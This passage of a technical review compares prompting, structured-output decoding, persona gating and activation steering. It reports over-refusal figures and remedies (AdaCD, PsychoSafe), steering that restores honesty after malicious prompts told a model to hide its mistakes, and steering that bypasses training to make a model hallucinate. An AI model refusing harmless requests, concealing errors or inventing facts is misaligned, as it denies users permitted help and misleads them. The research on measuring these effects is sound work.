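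The table gives four examples, calculated from the paper's baselines and changes. The prompts included a grammar and worked examples, and the software did not enforce the format.

| Model | Benchmark | Freeform | JSON, one call | JSON, two calls | JSON with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 84.4% | 79.1% | 86.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | ZebraLogic | 64.8% | 58.4% | 65.2% | 78.2% |
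| OLMo3-7B | MATH-500 | 90.5% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| OLMo3-7B | ZebraLogic | 69.3% | 65.0% | 74.2% | 54.0% |

The gains from thinking are partly unrelated to the format. Qwen3-32B's freeform accuracy on MATH-500 also rose with thinking, from 84.4% to 93.7%, so its accuracy was still 0.3 points lower with JSON. OLMo3-7B's freeform accuracy on ZebraLogic fell to 51.7% with thinking, so JSON doesn't explain its low score there. The length limit may be the cause, because each response had a limit of 8,192 tokens and some reached it.

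Answering in one call and reformatting in a second often gave better results than freeform answers alone, which wouldn't happen if the second call only copied the first answer. The second prompt includes the task, so the model may correct a mistake or add a missing answer while it reformats. That helps on a benchmark, but a developer who needs a faithful copy should check that the two answers match.

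The reformatting can also fail. When the second prompt gave Qwen3-8B a LaTeX grammar without worked examples, its ZebraLogic accuracy was 36.3 points below freeform, which was worse than with one call. With examples, it was 3 to 5 points above freeform.

Two calls roughly double the number of tokens and make the user wait longer. Thinking needs only one call, but the model still has to generate extra reasoning. For writing, two calls are the better choice. LaTeX lowered quality by 4.8 to 15.7 points in the five models tested, and using two calls reduced that loss to 0.5 to 7.0 points. With thinking and a single call, the loss was still 6.5 to 18.6 points, measured against freeform writing with thinking.

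Fan tested delayed formatting on the hardest MATH problems, in most cases averaging three runs:

| Model | Freeform | JSON throughout | Reasoning, then JSON | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% | about 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% | over 100% |

GPT-4o-mini's 19-point gain is better evidence that the order of the work matters than Haiku's recovery, because GPT-4o-mini's answers never reached the token limit. Most of Haiku's loss came from that limit and disappeared when Fan raised it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy with JSON, so it had nothing to recover.

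Delayed formatting needs only one call, but the model writes at least part of the solution twice. The response also contains ordinary text before the JSON, so the receiving program has to find the separator and discard everything before it.

### Enforcing the format only at the end

Delayed formatting doesn't guarantee valid output, and applying ordinary constrained decoding to the whole response would block free reasoning. CRANE, the decoding method proposed by Banerjee and colleagues, addresses both problems by extending the grammar to allow reasoning before the answer. The model writes freely until it produces a marker that opens the answer. From there to the closing marker, the software blocks every token that would break the required format. According to Fan, this can preserve the model's reasoning while keeping the output correct in both syntax and meaning.

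*Thinking Before Constraining* (2025) describes a similar switch, in which the model reasons freely until a trigger activates constrained decoding. Lee and colleagues report that this single-pass method recovers accuracy, much like having the model write a complete draft first. Both CRANE and this method avoid a second call, but the developer needs software that can turn on the constraint partway through a response.

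A simpler step is to check the order of the fields in the schema. This one puts the answer first:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "answer": {"type": "number"},
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["answer", "reasoning"]
}
```

A model that follows this order commits to a number and then writes a justification for it. The rewritten schema lets it work through the problem first:

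```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "answer": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer"]
}
```

JSON attaches no meaning to the order of fields, so a developer should check in the raw output that the reasoning comes before the answer. Putting it first adds only the tokens for the reasoning, and may be enough for a model that handles simple formats well. It won't be enough for many open models, which lost accuracy in tests by Lee and colleagues even though every schema had a reasoning field before the answer.

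### Using a persona only where it helps

PRISM, the method introduced by Hu and colleagues, trains a model to behave as if it had a persona, but only on requests where the persona is likely to improve the answer. The training uses the model's own output and has five steps:

1. The model writes requests suited to each of twelve personas.
2. It answers every request twice, with and without the persona.
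3. It compares the two answers in both orders. The persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
4. These results train a gate, a small classifier that predicts whether a persona would help with a given request.
5. The winning answers train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to reproduce the persona's behaviour without a persona in the prompt.

The gate calculates

R(x) = σ(W · h(x))

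where h(x) is the model's internal representation of request x after its first layer, W is a set of learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If R(x) is at least 0.5, the software turns the adapter on. Otherwise the original model answers. The adapter leaves the first layer unchanged, so the gate receives the same representation whether the adapter is on or off.

With PRISM, no model's MMLU accuracy fell by more than 0.4 points, whereas putting matched personas in the prompt lowered it for all five. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73 to 78% of the harmful requests in the safety tests. But the gate wasn't always needed to preserve accuracy. When Hu and colleagues trained adapters without a gate, MMLU accuracy fell by 4.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but by no more than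 0.1 for the other three models.

PRISM's gains were modest. MT-Bench scores rose from 7.56 to 7.76 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 8.74 to 8.99 for Mistral-7B and from 7.23 to 7.76 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the paper's margins are standard errors, only Llama's gain is clearly larger than the noise. Qwen's average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 60.3% to 63.7%, about half the gain from putting the safety persona in the prompt. Llama's stayed at 52.9%, although putting the persona in the prompt had raised it to 62.0%. PRISM had little effect on the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, because the gate sent at least 97.6% of their requests to the original model.

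A developer can also apply a simple rule, such as using a persona for writing and safety but not for factual questions. Hu and colleagues didn't test this combination, but their scores allow an estimate. Their overall score, out of 100, averages eight MT-Bench categories, four groups of MMLU subjects and three safety benchmarks. The middle column below assumes a matched persona for MT-Bench and safety, and no persona for MMLU.

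| Model | No persona | Persona except on MMLU | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 73.0 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9 | 71.8 | 81.5 |

The rule does about as well as PRISM for Qwen and Llama, without any training. For Mistral it does much worse, because personas lowered that model's MT-Bench scores. The overall score rises when a model refuses a harmful request but doesn't fall when it refuses a harmless one, so it may overstate how well both approaches work.

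I expect the rule to be the more practical choice for most products, provided the developer first checks that the persona improves the writing. PRISM requires access to the model's weights, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on models with seven or eight billion parameters. A direct instruction may have the same effect as a persona. In one of their examples, a writing persona improved an email by adding a subject line and three specific requests for feedback, which a prompt could simply ask for.

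### Reducing over-refusal

Qi and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal with a system prompt that tells the model how to recognize harmless requests. They took the prompt from earlier work and tested it on three open models that otherwise had no system prompt. They also tested AdaCD, their own decoding method. The table compares both methods with the fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B that Barmina and colleagues made for PsychoSafe.

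| Remedy | Model | Harmless refused, before → after | Harmful refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective prompt | Llama 3 8B | 32.6% → 46.4% | 99.3% → 98.7% |
| Corrective prompt | Gemma 2 9B | 41.2% → 39.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |
| Corrective prompt | Qwen3-8B | 14.8% → 22.7% | 99.4% → 99.5% |
| AdaCD | Llama 3 8B | 32.6% → 16.6% | 99.3% → 99.1% |
| AdaCD | Gemma 2 9B | 41.2% → 33.0% | 99.7% → 99.9% |
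| AdaCD | Qwen3-8B | 14.8% → 7.9% | 99.4% → 99.7% |
| PsychoSafe fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-27B | 13.2% → 3.6% | 59.0% → 17.0% |

The PsychoSafe row covers only XSTest, while the other rows average three benchmarks for each kind of request and use a different judge. Changes within a row are therefore more informative than differences between rows.

The corrective prompt made over-refusal worse in two of the three models. Asking a model to think about whether a request is dangerous may make refusal more likely. A developer whose safety prompt causes over-refusal should probably try shortening or removing its rules before adding new ones.

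Fine-tuning reduced over-refusal the most, but it also made the model refuse far fewer harmful XSTest requests. The model became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability, d′, fell from 1.34 to about 0.84) and refused less often overall (its refusal criterion rose from 0.44 to about 1.38). With the PsychoSafe system prompt added, the tuned model refused 9.2% of harmless requests and 26.5% of harmful ones.

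These results are surprising, because the training data consisted entirely of refusals. Barmina and colleagues suggest that the tuned model's training didn't carry over to requests outside the five risk areas, but the model also complied with none of SORRY-Bench's 403 plainly worded harmful instructions, which cover many other areas too.

The scoring may explain part of the contradiction. The tuned model often gave a generic crisis response, even to harmless factual questions. If the XSTest judge sometimes counted such a response as compliance, both reported refusal rates would be too low, and some users with harmless questions would still not get an answer. Fine-tuning also lowered the average relevance of the model's answers in the five risk areas from 3.90 to 3.37 out of 5 under the generic prompt, and its MMLU accuracy from 84.4% to 80.2% with no system prompt.

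### Contrastive decoding

AdaCD leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of the first few tokens, which largely determine whether a response becomes a refusal. At each of these steps, the software runs the model with and without the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and calculates

ΔP = softmax(f_refuse − f_plain)

Here f is the model's raw score for each possible token, and softmax turns the differences into probabilities. Tokens that the refusal prompt makes more likely, such as the start of an apology, have a high ΔP. The software then combines the two:

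P_new = P_refuse + α · s · ΔP

The multiplier α is 4.5, and s is either +1, which strengthens refusal, or −1, which weakens it. The software sets s to +1 only if the same token is most likely in both runs and the plain run's top probability is at least 90% of the other's. A plainly harmful request usually meets this test because the model would refuse it anyway, but a harmless request that looks dangerous often doesn't.

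For a question about killing in a video game, Qwen3-8B originally assigned a probability of 60.8% to "I", the start of a refusal, and less than 1% each to "Kill" and "Sure". After the software subtracted ΔP, the probability of "Kill" rose to 90.3% and that of "Sure" to 9.7%.

The choice between adding and subtracting matters because SelfCD, an earlier method that always subtracts, also reduced over-refusal but lowered refusals of harmful requests by 5 to 8 points. SelfCD may damage other abilities too. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 57% on MMLU with SelfCD and 70 to 72% with each of six other remedies. The comparison has no untreated model, but the other six scores are so similar that SelfCD probably caused the gap.

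The same comparison suggests that fine-tuning doesn't have to weaken refusals the way PsychoSafe's did. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 on XSTest after fine-tuning with a method called DCR and 0.79 with SelfCD. Its safety score was 0.94 with both. Wang and colleagues report no untreated baseline, so they can't show how much either method changed the scores.

AdaCD has the best results of the three remedies in the table, and it increased the time per token by only 2 to 5%. But the untreated models already refused more than 99% of the harmful requests, so the test gives little evidence about harder cases. Qi and colleagues also started from models without a system prompt, so they measured over-refusal that came from training. AdaCD may not work as well on refusals caused by a developer's safety rules. To use AdaCD, a developer also needs the model's token scores, which many hosted services don't provide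 in full.

### Measuring the cost of one's own prompt

Published averages can't tell a developer which sentence in a particular prompt is causing harm. A removal test can. Lee and colleagues used a similar design when they switched the grammar, the worked examples and constrained decoding on and off separately and compared the answers question by question. For a complete system prompt, the procedure could be:

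1. Divide the prompt into parts that make sense separately, such as the persona, each safety rule, the format request and the examples.
2. Collect a few hundred typical requests with known answers. Add harmless requests that look dangerous and harmful ones that the model should refuse.
3. Run the full prompt twice to see how many results change by chance. Then remove one part at a time and run the same requests again, during the same period and with the same settings.
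4. Score the answers in a way that doesn't depend on their format, and record how many reach the token limit.
5. For each removal, count the answers that became right and those that became wrong, and apply McNemar's test. Count refusals of harmless and harmful requests separately.
6. Replace any part that seems harmful with neutral text of the same length. If accuracy stays low, length may be the problem. If it recovers, the content is more likely to be responsible.
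7. Repeat the important comparisons on new requests before changing the product.

In a made-up example, removing a persona corrects 34 of 400 answers and makes 10 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by six percentage points, with an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.0004. If the developer tested six parts of the prompt, a simple correction for multiple tests divides the 0.05 threshold by six, to about 0.008, and the result is still significant. The developer then has to decide whether the persona's tone is worth more than the added accuracy.

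Lee and colleagues always described a format in the prompt when they enforced it, because the output was incoherent otherwise. A developer who removes the format request should therefore also turn off constrained decoding, which enforces the format.

Removing one part at a time can also miss a problem that either of two parts can cause alone. If either of two safety rules is enough to make the model refuse a harmless question, removing only one changes nothing. In other cases, one part hides the harm done by another. Nemotron3-nano's largest loss with XML appeared when the prompt contained only worked examples and disappeared when it also included a grammar. To catch such cases, the developer can also start with only the task, add the parts back one at a time, and then test any suspicious pair together.

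## Does steering do more damage than prompting?

In experiments that tested both, activation steering has usually done more damage than a well-written prompt. These experiments mostly used small open models, and some compared steering that had a strong effect with a prompt that had a weak one, which makes steering look worse than it is. When the two have about the same effect, a crude prompt can do more damage than a good steering method.

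### What the damage depends on

The harm that steering does depends on how strongly it changes the activations, which behaviour it targets and which tokens it affects.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, varied all of these on Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model malicious system prompts, which told it to conceal its own mistakes or to be dismissive towards people in distress. They then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. For each trait, they trained a simple classifier to separate the activations in good responses from those in bad ones. This gave them a direction v̂ along which the trait grows stronger and a boundary m between the two kinds of response. If ρ is a token's position along that direction, the three methods they compared change its activations h as follows:

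- The fixed method adds the same vector to every token: h′ = h + αv.
- The target method moves a token to a chosen position s on the good side, h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂, but only if ρ is below m.
- The mirror method pushes a token across the boundary in proportion to its distance from it, h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂, and also acts only if ρ is below m.

For each method, they looked for the layer and strength that restored the most of the trait while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. A judge model scored the responses from 0 to 100:

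| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious prompt, fixed method | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious prompt, target method | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious prompt, mirror method | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Coherence stayed high in every row, but the judge rated only the quality of the language, and fluent text can contain wrong answers. Herbster and colleagues therefore also ran MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which has a judge compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. The fixed method lowered scores on all three at the strengths the researchers had chosen, and scores collapsed at higher strengths.

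The mirror method preserved these scores best, but it also restored the least honesty, 62 points compared with 77 for the target method. It may have done less damage partly because it changed less. The difference in compassion was smaller, so the mirror method's advantage there is more convincing.

Steering Llama towards compassion with the target method did little damage, but steering it towards honesty lowered its benchmark scores. Herbster and colleagues traced the loss to Llama's activations for ordinary questions, which lie close to the honesty boundary or below it. As a result, the method also steered text that had nothing to do with honesty. Steering Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty with the same method did not cause this loss.

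Too much steering strength can weaken the target behaviour as well as damage the output. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried strengths from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B, for 50 behaviours that ranged from using double spaces to impersonating Marie Curie. The target behaviour grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then weakened. Coherence fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths.

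*SteeringControl* (2025) compared five popular steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Poor combinations severely disrupted behaviours other than the one being steered. Developers therefore can't assume that a setting that is safe for one behaviour is safe for another.

### Why the effects must match

To compare steering with prompting fairly, researchers need to either adjust the steering strength until both methods change the behaviour by the same amount, or measure the damage over a range of strengths. Suppose a prompt raises a model's humour rating from 1 to 2 without lowering its accuracy, while steering raises the rating to 4 and lowers accuracy by ten points. This doesn't show that prompting is safer, because a prompt forceful enough to reach 4 might also lower accuracy.

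In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) did not match the effects in this way. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. A developer describes a behaviour in words, and the tool generates examples with and without it. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, to find the features that distinguish the two sets. Finally, it calculates how far to change each one.

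The test covered 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and wrote out their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each response showed the behaviour and how coherent it was, both on a five-point scale.

| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
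| Llama 3.1 8B | prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on the small model and 12.1 on the large one (70B), while the prompts did not lower it. But on the large model, the prompts raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 points, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer, and prompts with so little effect should do almost no damage. The large-model result shows that Auto Steer was harmful at this setting, but it doesn't show that an equally effective prompt would have been harmless.

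Prompts can also lower accuracy on this benchmark. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, matched personas lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy by 22 points, though in that test the model had to choose an answer letter without reasoning first.

On the 8B model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer produced a larger effect with less damage. Using both raised the behaviour score by 1.08 points, almost twice as much as Auto Steer alone, and lowered accuracy by 11.2 points instead of 17.8. The model lost about 10 points of accuracy for each point of behaviour gained, compared with 32 for Auto Steer alone. On the 70B model, adding the prompt to steering roughly halved both the effect and the accuracy loss.

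The prompts may have had so little effect because a request to be funny competes with the requirement to reason through an exam question. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an earlier test of Auto Steer on ten behaviours and 30 prompts, found that plain instructions changed behaviour strongly without harming coherence. Steering changed behaviour less and lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. The difference in how much they changed behaviour can't explain steering's greater harm, because steering strongly enough to match the instructions would probably have lowered coherence further.

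The damage in *Mind the Performance Gap* also varied greatly between behaviours. Steering the 8B model to be concise left its accuracy at 60.8%, close to normal. Steering it to be educational and accessible lowered accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as random guessing. An educational style suits exam questions, so the drop can't come from a conflict between the behaviour and the task. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that most of the damage comes from the way steering changes the activations rather than from the behaviours themselves.

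Sprejer and colleagues counted responses with no readable answer as wrong, which accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Most of these responses were incoherent, so they don't show that the model had lost the relevant knowledge, though they would be as useless to a user as wrong answers. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the steering strength that Goodfire recommends, and a lower setting might have done less damage.

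### Twenty-three methods on the same tests

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of a single setting by testing most steering methods at a range of strengths. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods on Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most are steering methods, but two are kinds of prompt and two are kinds of fine-tuning.

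Yang and colleagues tried to make a model bring 500 concepts, one at a time, into its answers to ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 (concept absent) to 2 (clearly present). For the tailored prompt, another language model wrote a separate instruction for each concept. The fixed prompt used the same sentence every time, which told the model to include content related to the concept "even if it is not related to the question".

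They measured eleven side effects:

- For language, they measured fluency and whether the answer was relevant to the request.
- For ability, they used MMLU, IFEval, easy problems from MATH, and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.
- For safety and reliability, they used TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, two measures of social bias, the share of harmful requests the model complied with and the share of harmless requests it refused.

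For each measure on which a higher score is better, the damage is

D = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the scale

The sign is reversed for the others. The composite is the average of the eleven values, so a composite of 0.10 means the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their range.

On both models, no steering method had a stronger effect than the tailored prompt without causing more side effects, as measured by this composite. The strongest steering method, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. It is trained to imitate the effect of a prompt, acts at every layer and varies its strength from token to token. Trained methods such as A-PSR generally did less damage relative to their effect than methods that only compared average activations.

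The tailored prompt has only one level of strength, so this result doesn't show that it does less damage than steering at every level of effect. A developer who wants a slight effect might still do better with gentle steering. We also don't know whether a more forceful prompt could match A-PSR's effect with less damage.

Weighting the eleven measures equally is an arbitrary choice, but it hardly affects the result. Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of the draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model, no other method beat the tailored prompt on both effect and damage. These shares fell to 89% and 92% when they drew weights that put most of the emphasis on a few measures. Some steering methods did beat the tailored prompt on individual measures, so a developer who cares about only one ability would do better to look at that measure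 directly.

The ranking changes more if the score rewards a stronger effect. AxBench, an earlier benchmark for steering, combines concept, relevance and fluency scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. By this measure, A-PSR improved the 9B model's answers to English requests by 1.18 points, and the tailored prompt improved them by 1.03. The steered answers were less relevant and less fluent but the concept was more prominent, so the tradeoff is worthwhile only if the developer needs the stronger effect.

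A-PSR's advantage over the tailored prompt also depends on having enough training data. A-PSR was ahead with 144 examples per concept, but in a separate test with only 24, its improvement was 0.91 and the tailored prompt's was 1.06. The order also reversed on the 2B model.

### The damage per unit of effect

The results for English requests can be compared by the relevance lost for each point gained in the concept score, which takes the size of the effect into account. Both scores run from 0 to 2. The table includes RePS, which learns a steering vector from preferred and rejected answers, and DiffMean, which subtracts one average activation from another.

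| Method | Concept gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Loss per point, 2B | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Loss per point, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

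DiffMean, the simplest of the three steering methods, reduced relevance almost as much as it increased concept expression. The tailored prompt reduced relevance far less than any other method in the table.

On the 2B model, the wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice between prompting and steering. Replacing the tailored prompt with the fixed one raised the loss per point by 0.28, and replacing it with A-PSR raised it by 0.25. On the 9B model, the wording mattered more than that choice, as the same replacements raised the loss per point by 0.32 and 0.11, respectively.

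Some of the methods had nearly equal effects, so we can also compare their losses directly. On the 2B model, the tailored prompt and RePS raised the concept score by 0.96 and 0.92 points, but RePS lost more than four times as much relevance. On the 9B model, the fixed prompt and A-PSR raised the score by 1.45 and 1.41 points, and the prompt lost more than twice as much relevance as steering did. But the prompt didn't reduce fluency, which fell by 0.10 points with A-PSR.

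These ratios penalize strong methods such as A-PSR, because damage often grows faster than the effect. The fixed prompt also told the model to include the concept even where it didn't belong, so part of the lost relevance came from the model following instructions. The language model that wrote the tailored prompts received a similar instruction, yet its prompts did much less harm. The figures cover 50 concepts with 20 requests each, and Yang and colleagues report no margins of error for them.

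Some of the damage from steering may come from the choice of layer. Most of the steering methods changed only layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the 2B model and halfway through the 9B model. On both models, a version of A-PSR that acted only at that layer lost about twice as much relevance per point as the version that acted at every layer.

Steering also did more harm when users wrote in languages other than English. Yang and colleagues tested the 2B model with the same steering settings on matching requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish from an existing dataset. DiffMean's loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and A-PSR's from 0.48 to 0.58, while their effects on the concept hardly changed. The tailored prompt's loss also rose, from 0.11 to 0.20. Checking only English responses would therefore underestimate the damage from any of these methods.

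Both Gemma models are small and date from 2024. The tailored prompt and A-PSR each lost much less relevance per point on the larger model, so it is unclear from these two models whether the gap between prompting and steering would persist in a current frontier model.

### Where steering does as well or better

A developer can set the steering strength to any number, but it is harder to control a model that precisely with words. "Be slightly more formal" may have no effect, and "be much more formal" may have too much. In SteerScope, some weak steering interventions raised the 2B model's MMLU accuracy, and the gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the direction. A random disturbance would probably have had a similar effect in both directions, so the gains seem to come from the concept being steered.

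Steering can also have a larger effect than an ordinary prompt. On the 2B model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points, more than either prompt did. On the 9B model, however, the fixed prompt had a slightly larger effect than A-PSR at its chosen strength.

For some behaviours, simple steering works about as well as prompting. Bas and Novak compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts that told the model who to be. GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each response showed the intended behaviour:

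| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering scored slightly higher in the top two rows, but Bas and Novak give no margins of error, so these results are best read as a tie. Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can shift a model's general disposition but can't supply the specific knowledge needed to portray Marie Curie convincingly. That would explain the pattern, but they steered only one layer, and other layers might work better for characters and public figures.

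Steering had its biggest advantage in making the model hallucinate, where it scored over 60 points higher than prompting. Training may lead a model to resist a prompt that asks for invented facts, and steering can bypass that resistance. This could help researchers study such failures, but it could also help someone misuse an open model.

Responses were much worse with steering than with prompting. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompts. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, 78.6 with prompted GPT-4.1 and 82.4 with prompted Llama. The steered averages cover all trials. If these include the strongest settings, at which coherence approached zero, a developer who chose a sensible strength would see less damage. The averages also combine all 50 behaviours, so they don't show whether steering matched prompting on personality traits without making the responses less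 coherent.

Steering may be most valuable when a model's problem doesn't come from its prompt. Herbster and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made less honest. The model scored 46.2% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Steering with a vector taken from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. They don't compare this with a prompt that asks the altered model to be honest, which would be simpler to try first. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that host closed models don't normally provide.

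### Safety rules and formats

SteerScope's results may not apply to following a safety rule or writing valid JSON, because those tasks are very different from adding a concept to an answer. There is some evidence that steering works poorly for formats. In the tests by Bas and Novak, it worked for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than a prompt. A JSON answer needs particular brackets and quotation marks in particular places, and adding the same vector to every token doesn't specify where they go. Even if asking for JSON lowers an open model's accuracy by a few points, steering is unlikely to be a good replacement.

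Refusal is a more natural target because a single vector can strengthen or weaken it. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its safety training. But it also lowered the model's scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal. The features that control refusal may therefore also contribute to other abilities.

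A safety prompt can have the same kind of side effect. PsychoSafe, for example, lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score on HellaSwag. To find out which method does more harm, an experimenter would have to adjust the steering strength until both made the model refuse the same share of harmful requests, then compare benchmark scores and refusals of harmless requests. The losses in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* aren't enough to decide this alone, because they don't show how much performance the model would have lost with an equally effective safety prompt.

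Developers can also steer in the other direction, to reduce over-refusal. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) warns that this can falsely look successful if an evaluation counts only how many more harmless requests the model answers, because the model may now answer harmful ones too. The paper proposes also checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests, including under jailbreak attacks, and whether it keeps its general abilities. In signal detection terms, steering against refusal may only raise the refusal criterion, c, without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety prompts also mostly change c, but they lower it.

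SteerScope measured refusals of harmless requests, although it steered towards concepts rather than refusal. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on each side effect, and the ranking for these false refusals correlated weakly or not at all with most of the others, and sometimes negatively. A method that preserves MMLU accuracy and fluency may therefore still cause false refusals. Some of the mismatch could be noise, because the refusals were judged by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that also made many labelling errors in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study.

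Steering only the tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary, as the target and mirror methods do, might reduce false refusals because it could leave most ordinary requests alone. Herbster and colleagues leave refusal to future work. The result would still depend on how well the boundary separates harmful requests from harmless ones that look dangerous. If the activations for "How do I kill a computer process?" fall on the harmful side, the method will push the model to refuse, much as steering with the honesty boundary changed Llama's answers to ordinary questions.
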